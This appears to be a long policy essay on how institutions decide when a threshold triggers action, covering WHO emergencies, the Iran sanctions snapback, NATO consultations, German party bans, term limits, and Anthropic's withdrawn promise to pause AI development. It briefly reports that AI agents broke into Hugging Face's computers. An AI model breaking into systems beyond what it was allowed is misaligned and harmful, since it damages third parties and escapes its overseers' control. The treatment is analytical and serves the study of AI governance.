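The International Health Regulations, which cover nearly every country, divide the determination between the country with the outbreak and the World Health Organization (WHO). The country must assess urgent reports of disease within 48 hours. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the event might be an international emergency, which it judges by four questions:

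- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires it. WHO's director-general then takes advice from an expert committee and decides whether to declare an international emergency. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. A declaration leads only to recommendations, which countries are free to ignore.

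WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola, even though the recommendations that come with a declaration are voluntary. It learned of the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal messages that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior staff had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it might anger the affected countries, harm their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Other governments often respond to a declaration by closing borders and cancelling flights, and WHO depends on the affected country to let its staff in.

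The delay over COVID-19 was shorter. WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on a Wuhan website on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial answer within 24 hours. The expert committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were about 7,800 confirmed cases. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have made the declaration at the first meeting. It also found that many governments waited through February, after the declaration, to see what would happen. That month of waiting probably mattered more than the week's delay in declaring. A better rule for declaring emergencies wouldn't have prevented the wait, because the declaration didn't oblige anyone to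 act.

Reporting an outbreak under the regulations can also hurt the country that reports it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects such bans has a reason to keep answering "not yet" to the third question.

Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States had rejected them that July. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Countries still face no penalty for late notification. Negotiators considered adding a lower level of alert for events short of an emergency,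 but left it out. This would have addressed the delay over Ebola more directly, since WHO could have warned other countries in the spring without declaring an emergency.

### How the Iran deal got round the veto

The UN Security Council is easier to block than any of these bodies, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and its European allies feared that if Iran broke the limits, Russia or China would veto new sanctions.

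Resolution 2231 solved this by reversing the default, much as the EU did with deficit fines. Any country taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". France, Britain and the United States could each veto such a resolution, so any one of them could bring the sanctions back. Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to prevent this, because vetoing the resolution would also bring the sanctions back.

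France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes and got four, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (Mishra (2025), *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the nuclear deal for six months, and lost with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Scoop (2025), *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*). The sanctions returned the next evening. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass new sanctions in the ordinary way, but Russia and China could have vetoed them. They couldn't veto the snapback because the sanctions returned by default unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

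Russia and China do not accept that it was valid. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the mechanism by failing to meet their own obligations and reimposing national sanctions (Security Council Report (2025)). They also claimed that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which allows 35 days to settle a disagreement, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that it had failed. The wording of the resolution supports the Europeans, since it requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. By the time they used the mechanism, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, although the deal allowed only 3.67.

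Governments can dispute whether a state has the right to notify, as they did when the United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the UN didn't restore the sanctions.

The mechanism also did not make anyone start it. Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in 2019, and the Europeans waited six years to use snapback, partly because they hoped to save the agreement. They acted seven weeks before their right to use it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. That expiry date worked as a deadline, which Section 7008 lacks.

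A default can restore a legal duty to apply sanctions, but each country enforces sanctions within its own borders, and Russia calls this default null and void. Russia and China can also obstruct sanctions in the Council's sanctions committees, which work by consensus.

### A treaty that would halt AI training

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in 2024. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe AI training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Their public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. Developers could keep training advanced general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below some level, such as 0.002 per cent (one in 50,000) a year. The proposal takes that figure from nuclear reactors,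 but no existing test could establish that an AI system's risk was so small.

The institutes are independent of AI companies, but they belong to governments that would stand to lose from a halt. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each have a 30 per cent chance, independently, of declaring a real danger against their own government's wishes. If the treaty required both to declare, the halt would happen 9 per cent of the time. If either were enough, it would happen 51 per cent of the time. The second rule would also produce more false alarms, and a country that was behind in AI might declare a danger to hold back the leader. The proposal doesn't specify which rule would apply.

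### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to something much milder. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that Beijing kept the term "AI". The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

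In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal under development. Neither government appears to have published a definition of a serious incident or a time limit for reporting one.

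Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what the definition should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack, which involved nearly 700 agents but did not shut down a hospital, would meet Triolo's definition but not Chan's.

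Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report to it. Slow domestic reporting would delay warnings between governments. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If Washington relied on reports like these, it could keep a promise to warn Beijing within a day of learning about an incident, and the warning could still arrive about two weeks after the incident.

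### Which arrangements create a duty to consult?

| Arrangement | Event that starts it | Who can start it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | An outbreak that meets two of four criteria, or a listed disease | The country with the outbreak | It notifies WHO within 24 hours |
| Iran snapback, until October 2025 | A serious breach, in one participant's view | Any participant | Sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted |
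| NATO's Article 4 | A threat to any member, in one member's view | Any member | All members consult |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (proposed) | AI too close to escaping control | AI safety institutes | Members halt unsafe training |
| US-China channel | "SI" or "AI" incidents, with no published definition | Presumably either country | No published duty |

Only the health regulations define the event in any detail. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty doesn't need a definition, because members must consult whenever any one of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. The others don't have to agree on the facts first, and the member that feels threatened has no reason to hide them.

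Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty on 10 September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. NATO's council met the same day, and two days later the alliance announced extra air defences for its eastern members. Estonia invoked the article on 19 September, after Russian fighter jets crossed its border. Estonia's request was only the ninth since 1949, so letting a single member call for consultations has not led to many false alarms. But consultation doesn't guarantee help. When Turkey asked for protection before the Iraq war in 2003, France, Germany and Belgium held up the planning for days.

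A rule like Article 4 would suit slow changes in AI better than an incident channel. A developer whose share of frontier computing power grows from 35 to 45 per cent has not caused an incident, but another country could still regard the change as a threat and ask for a meeting. The two kinds of rule could also be combined. A defined list, like the one for diseases, would oblige a government to report what only it knows, such as an accident inside one of its laboratories. If the government failed to report, another country would still have the right to demand a meeting.

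NATO's members are allies, though, and a rival may treat a demand for talks as an accusation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China broke no agreement by refusing. A rule like Article 4 would have obliged it to take the call, but it could still have refused and openly breached the treaty.

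## Can a constitution bind a state against those who capture it?

Other governments may have little reason to declare that a country is losing its democracy. A country can instead put the response in its own constitution, so that its judges, legislators and citizens can use it against a government that is making itself hard to remove. Some constitutions let a court ban parties that want to abolish democracy, some permanently forbid certain amendments, and many limit how long a president can serve. All these rules depend on institutions that such a government will try to control.

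### Militant democracy

The term "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). Loewenstein, a jurist who had left Germany after the Nazis took power, used it to describe a democracy that restricts those who would use its freedoms to abolish it. He saw fascism less as a set of ideas than as a technique for winning power. Fascists used free speech to discredit parliament, won seats to paralyse it, and marched in uniform to intimidate opponents. He thought democracies should outlaw party militias and, if necessary, the parties themselves.

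Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) reviews countries that had tried this, starting with Finland, a new republic under threat from radicals on both left and right. In 1932 the Finnish authorities put down a far-right uprising and dissolved the Lapua Movement behind it under a law the movement had wanted used against communists.

A response meant to prevent one lock-in can cause another, as happened in Estonia. In March 1934 its head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared a state of emergency to stop a far-right veterans' movement from winning the coming elections. He then called off the elections, suspended parliament and banned all parties, and he stayed in power until the Soviet occupation of 1940.

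### Germany's eternity clause

In March 1933 Germany's parliament ended the country's democracy by passing the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. The vote was outwardly legal, with the two-thirds majority that a constitutional change required, but the Nazis had already arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding.

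West Germany's drafters responded with Article 79(3) of the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. It bars amendments that affect human dignity, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the country's division into states that take part in lawmaking. Lawyers call such a provision an eternity clause. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found that more than half of the constitutions adopted between 1989 and 2013 made some provision unamendable.

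An eternity clause has an unusually strong response, because a forbidden amendment is void and no majority can override that. But a court still has to decide that the amendment is forbidden. Under Article 79(3), Germany's eternity clause, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld amendments on wiretapping in 1970 and asylum in 1996. The clause has never had to stop a government trying to dismantle democracy. It also doesn't expressly protect itself, so a government could try to repeal it first and then amend what it protects. Most German lawyers think this would also be invalid, but an independent court would have to agree.

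In December 2024, with the capture of courts in Hungary and Poland in mind, parliament gave the court itself more protection. It wrote the number of judges and their single 12-year terms into the Basic Law, so a simple majority can no longer change them. But it left the two-thirds vote needed to elect a judge in ordinary law, which a simple majority can still change.

### Too small to ban, then too big

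Under the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament can apply for a ban, and the Constitutional Court decides. It has banned two parties in 75 years, as Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) notes. *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil* counts five applications in all, including one in 1993 against a group that the court didn't consider a real party. The other four were:

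| Party | Application | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party (SRP), neo-Nazi | 1951 | 11% in Lower Saxony in 1951 | Banned in 1952 |
| Communist Party (KPD) | 1951 | 2.2% nationally in 1953 | Banned in 1956 |
| National Democratic Party (NPD), neo-Nazi | 2001 | 0.4% nationally in 2002 | Case dropped in 2003 |
| NPD | 2013 | 1.3% nationally in 2013 | No ban, in 2017 |

In the 1952 case, the court defined the free democratic basic order as the opposite of rule by force. This order includes human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, and the right of several parties to compete and form an opposition. The court found that the SRP rejected this order, citing the party's resemblance to the Nazi party in leadership, structure and programme.

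In its 1956 ruling, the court added that it could ban a party only if the party had an "actively belligerent, aggressive attitude" towards the democratic order, since merely disagreeing with that order is lawful. But the party didn't need a realistic chance of success, so the court could ban the KPD even though the KPD had no seats in the federal parliament.

The first NPD case collapsed because the intelligence services had informants among the party's leaders, as Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*. Nobody could be sure how much of the evidence came from the state's agents. Three of the eight judges objected to continuing, and a ban needs six votes.

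In 2017 the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, changed its test for banning a party. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* calls a ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democracy has against an organised enemy. The judges held that a party "seeks" to abolish democracy only if weighty evidence makes its success at least possible. The court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), describes the NPD's aim as an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, which would violate human dignity. The court did not ban the NPD because the party was too weak to achieve this.

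The new test makes false alarms less likely but delays the response. In a January 2025 debate in the federal parliament, the Green politician Renate Künast objected that the NPD could not be too small to ban while the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a much larger far-right party, was too big (Magyar Nemzet, *Történelmi vita a Bundestagban az AfD betiltásáról*, 2025). No legal rule makes a party too big to ban, but a ban takes away the party's seats and forbids it to re-form, measures that are much harder to enforce when a quarter of voters support it.

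Suppose the court thinks a party could succeed once it has 10 per cent of the vote, and a ban becomes unworkable at 30 per cent. A party that gains 4 points a year is between these limits for five years. If the application takes a year to prepare and the court takes three years to rule, politicians have one year to decide whether to apply.

These figures are plausible. The second NPD case took just over three years. The AfD won 10.4 per cent in the federal election of September 2021 and 20.8 per cent in February 2025, so a case that began after the first election might have ended when the party had twice the support.

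A milder response can start earlier. After the 2017 ruling, parliament amended the Basic Law so that the court can exclude an anti-democratic party from public funding even if the party has no prospect of success. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

### The AfD in December 2026

Germany's domestic intelligence service classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation in May 2025. The AfD sued, and in February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne suspended the classification. The court found it sufficiently certain that some people in the party work against the democratic order, but not that they determine the party's overall character. The service may still watch the AfD as a suspected case. According to dpa-AFX's *Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März* (2026), the main hearing starts on 10 March 2027, and the loser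 can appeal. The intelligence services of five states also classify the AfD's branches there as extremist.

The Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, published a 1,500-page report in June arguing that the AfD is unconstitutional and that an application to ban the party would probably succeed (Towfigh Nia (2026), *German legal opinion says far-right AfD party is unconstitutional*). The society found that the party no longer has any faction that openly and consistently opposes its radicals, which directly addresses the Cologne court's doubt (news.at, *Chancen für AfD-Verbotsantrag stehen gut*). In August more than a thousand lawyers called for an application "before it is too late" (n-tv (2026), *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*). Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, and Cem Özdemir, a Green, proposed concentrating on four eastern branches (Deutschlandfunk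 (2026), *Pistorius und Özdemir plädieren für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*).

No one has applied for a ban on the AfD. The Social Democrats want a working group of federal and state officials to examine the evidence, but the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies are mostly reluctant. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, says that politicians should make the AfD superfluous by governing well. The interior ministers' conference in Hamburg ended in early December without a joint decision (*IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*). In a May poll cited by Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent of voters opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

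Several Christian Democratic ministers want to wait for the Cologne court. The Basic Law doesn't require this, but there is a good reason to wait, because a failed application would let the AfD claim that the country's highest court had cleared it. But if Cologne rules in mid-2027, an application then takes a year to prepare, and the case lasts as long as the NPD's, the Constitutional Court will not decide until the second half of 2031, more than two years after the next regular federal election.

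The AfD may gain control of a German state. It won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt in September and 39 of the 83 seats, according to Infokava's *AfD could lead a German state for the first time*. Its candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, is three votes short of a majority (Kissmann (2026), *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*). The state parliament votes by secret ballot on 8 December. If no one is elected in the first two rounds and the members decline to call new elections, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough in the third (Deutschlandfunk's *AfD reicht Wahlvorschlag für Siegmund offiziell ein* (2026)). One small party plans to abstain, which would leave 39 members on each side.

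An AfD government there would run the state intelligence service that classifies the party's state branch as extremist. It would also cast the state's four votes in the upper chamber, one of the three bodies that can apply for a ban. A party strong enough to justify a response may therefore also gain influence over the bodies that monitor it and respond to it.

The interior ministers have prepared for this. They used to decide unanimously, so one AfD minister could have blocked any decision, but they now need only 13 of 16 votes. The federal parliament has also approved a bill that would let intelligence services share less with a particular state if cooperation threatened vital security interests (dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*). These steps were much easier than a ban because they deprive no one of a vote and don't require proof of what the AfD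 intends.

### Do presidents obey term limits?

Term limits provide far more evidence than party bans, because hundreds of presidents have reached them. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins describe term limits as precommitments that restrict a country's ability to keep a popular leader. A term limit is also a clear threshold, because nobody disputes when eight years have passed.

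Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 occasions since 2000 when a president's final term was due to end, in 106 countries. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded, and no president simply ignored the constitution. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are left out.

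| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Courts rarely helped enforce term limits. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an attempt to evade them, when it blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010; Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. In 30 per cent of the successful evasions, a court helped the president. Amending a constitution takes many votes, but a president who controls the highest court only has to persuade a few judges.

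When attempts to amend the constitution failed, it was usually because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to parliament. In Senegal, a court let Abdoulaye Wade run for a third term in 2012, but the voters defeated him. Versteeg and her co-authors suggest that an amendment gives the opposition a visible event to organise around. But protests may succeed partly because they break out against weaker presidents. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed, probably because only the most powerful presidents tried to abolish them.

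Term limits may still restrain some presidents. Only 40 of the 234 occasions ended in a successful evasion, and some presidents may have left because an attempt looked too risky. A limit that lets presidents return after a break may also be easier to enforce. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to leave if they may run again later, and that rivals can grow stronger in the meantime. Vladimir Putin installed Dmitry Medvedev as president and later returned to the office, but most presidents who have relied on a loyal successor have lost control.

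### How Honduras lost an unamendable rule

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single four-year term and prohibited any amendment of that limit. Anyone who proposed changing it could be barred from public office for ten years. It is hard to write a stronger rule. The army removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after his opponents accused him of planning to get around the term limit.

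In December 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. Late that year a former president and 15 members of Congress asked the chamber to set the ban aside, and in April 2015 it agreed.

The court couldn't amend the ban, so it held that the ban conflicted with rights to free expression and political participation under the American Convention on Human Rights, which Honduras had ratified before adopting the constitution. The judges found no pressing social need for the ban and thought it disproportionate after ten successful elections. They added that when norms conflict, a judge should choose the one more favourable to the individual. Hernández won a second term in the disputed election of 2017. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021, too late to affect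 the result, that the convention contains no right to indefinite re-election.

Versteeg and her co-authors describe similar rulings in Nicaragua and Bolivia. An eternity clause can't prevent such rulings, because a court with the final say on whether an amendment is valid usually also has the final say on what the clause means.

### South Korea's response to martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members, at least 151 of 300, demand it. Members climbed fences to get past the police while staff blocked doors with furniture. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

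Removing him took longer. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote, but on 14 December 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than necessary, which suspended him at once. The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes. The acting president refused to fill the vacancies until the parties agreed on the candidates, so the Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two judges. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. The constitution required an election within 60 days, and the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won it on 3 June.

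The rules worked partly because martial law is easy to recognise, the Assembly could act without the president's consent, and Yoon's suspension and the election deadline needed no further vote. But it also mattered that the opposition already held 192 seats. If Yoon's party had controlled the Assembly, the outcome would have depended on how many of its members opposed him.

It also mattered that people hesitated to obey. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had ordered troops to drag members out of the chamber, and it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passivity of soldiers and police. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a ruler with an automated army would no longer face this restraint.

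A government that erodes democracy gradually may never take a single step that clearly triggers a constitutional defence. *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* (Ginsburg and Huq, 2018) warns that older ways of defending democracy may not work against "death by a thousand cuts". Fidesz eroded democracy in Hungary without using soldiers, so a rule against martial law would not have applied to anything it did.

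### Is militant democracy democratic?

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1932 that a democracy that uses force to hold out against the majority has already stopped being a democracy. In *Democracy constrained or militant*, Croce (2024) sees Loewenstein's theory as a kind of conservatism that can damage democracy. Banning a party can also mean treating millions of voters' complaints as a police matter. Philipp Amthor, a Christian Democrat, warned in the 2025 debate that applying for a ban would make martyrs of the AfD.

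Defenders reply that voters have a right to choose their government, but no right to take that choice away from voters at the next election. This argument justifies restricting only parties that would take that choice away. It doesn't justify banning a party because it wants less immigration or wants to leave the EU.

In Thailand, courts have used party bans against the opposition. The reformist Move Forward party won the most seats in the 2023 election. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved it and banned its leaders from politics for ten years, ruling that its campaign to soften the law against insulting the monarchy was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order. That wording is close to the German test. The main difference is the court, which had already dissolved several parties that threatened the military and royalist establishment. Move Forward's remaining members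 of parliament formed a new party within two days.

Turkey's record is harder to interpret. Its Constitutional Court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998, though it had recently led the government. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2003, holding that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its plans. By then former members, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had founded another party and won an election. In 2008 six of the Turkish court's 11 judges voted to ban that party too, one fewer than necessary. Erdoğan's governments later brought the courts largely under their influence, and in 2021 prosecutors applied to ban the main pro-Kurdish party. Some see Erdoğan's rule as proof that the six judges were right, but the power to ban parties, which they had tried to use against his party, also passed to him.

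One safeguard is to limit bans to parties that use or advocate violence, as the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, recommended in 1999. This would protect peaceful opposition parties but also exempt a party that planned to dismantle democracy through legislation. A legislature has to choose which risk to accept, and the right choice depends heavily on how far it trusts its courts.

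### Making one thing permanent

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years. An eternity clause, by contrast, makes one decision irreversible to protect people's ability to reverse decisions, which looks like a contradiction.

The contradiction is smaller if the clause protects only the means of changing course. A rule that elections must continue leaves later generations free to reverse any policy that an election can decide, while a vote to end elections would take all those choices from them. An imperfect clause can still help. Suppose each election has a 2 per cent chance of producing a majority that would abolish elections. The chance that voters still have the right to choose after 20 elections is about 67 per cent. If an eternity clause stops half of these attempts, that chance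 rises to 82 per cent.

Many such clauses protect much more. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred later amendments from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Turkey's constitution makes secularism unamendable, and in 2008 its Constitutional Court relied on this to strike down an amendment that would have let women wear headscarves at universities. Even Article 79(3) protects Germany's federal structure, although many democracies are not federal.

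In practice, an eternity clause usually lasts only until people replace the constitution. Under Article 146 of the Basic Law, the German people may one day freely adopt a new one, though lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) would still limit what it could contain. A new constitution is the obvious way round an eternity clause, and the five presidents who used one to restart their terms all succeeded. But it is also risky, because a constituent assembly is harder to control than a legislature. When Colombia's court told Uribe that only a new constitution could give him a third term, he chose to leave office. Robert Mugabe allowed Zimbabwe to write a new constitution, and it included the country's first presidential term limits.

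## What happened to the triggers that AI companies set for themselves?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever its leaders agree to, which is much easier than amending a constitution. AI companies have still tied thresholds to some promises that would be expensive to keep. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and withdrew the promise in February 2026 without having paused under it. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would lose rights once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), then dropped the clause before anyone used it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new model might have crossed the highest threshold in its policy. It held back parts of its work and released the model within four weeks.

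### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies and that these policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

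The promise had an escape clause in a footnote. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version of the policy made the clause much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Like Lohmann's escape clause, this one placed a burden on whoever used it, but Anthropic would decide for itself whether the conditions applied.

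The policy did produce one substantial response. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to make a model's weights harder to steal and to stop people from using the model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that its new model's risk was low, though it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous.

Karnofsky, whose if-then commitments resemble the policy's original design, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on it. He thinks that without something like the policy, the company's models would have been easier to "jailbreak" (trick into giving forbidden help). Better protection needed work from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked.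 He is less sure about the policy's effect on security, where staff disagreed on whether the goal included stopping theft by skilled employees. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, but the protections exist, and Anthropic still promises to keep them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The next levels would have been far harder to meet, because people generally understood them to require security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it had the same effect.

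Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed theft | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
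| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own | Anthropic strengthens its own if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic's main reason was that rivals would not stop. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The other reason was that the thresholds had become so burdensome that Anthropic had a motive not to declare them crossed. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself but doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

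This is unusually direct evidence of the motive for not declaring that a trigger has been met. The State Department had a similar motive in Egypt's case, but it was applying a law imposed by Congress. Anthropic came under pressure to avoid reaching its thresholds even though it had written them itself and employed people who believed in them.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The reports explain why it decided to go ahead with a model, and cover some models it uses only internally. The policy has therefore moved away from a fixed response and towards requiring Anthropic to explain its decisions.

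### The grey zone

Karnofsky also has an objection to the pause that would apply even if Anthropic resisted the pressure. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can neither make a good case that its model is safe nor persuade most people that it is dangerous. Suppose Anthropic's experts thought there was a 15 per cent chance that a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon. The company couldn't honestly call the risk low, but a rival or a senator could reply that the model was probably harmless.

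The grey zone can last a long time. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after paying for a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that he and others were wrong to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a call for global action to succeed. A company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

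This is a strong argument against a pause by one company, especially one meant to alarm everyone else, but a much weaker one against a law that binds every developer. Such a law could require a halt whenever a developer fails to show that the risk is low, so nobody would have to prove danger and no rival could gain by continuing. Karnofsky prefers a similar rule, under which developers would make a safety case to a regulator, somewhat as drug companies do, if there were enough political support. But legislators would have to pass the law before they had the evidence that usually persuades them. The grey zone may be even wider for reversibility, which is harder to test than a model's capabilities.

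### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and relied on the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the risk reports, since no other leading company explains its decisions in such a structured way.

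They still worry that a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model will not cause the alarm that a pause would have. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it has to show a report to an outside reviewer only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the text. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. Williams and Freund add that if rivals are the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation that binds them.

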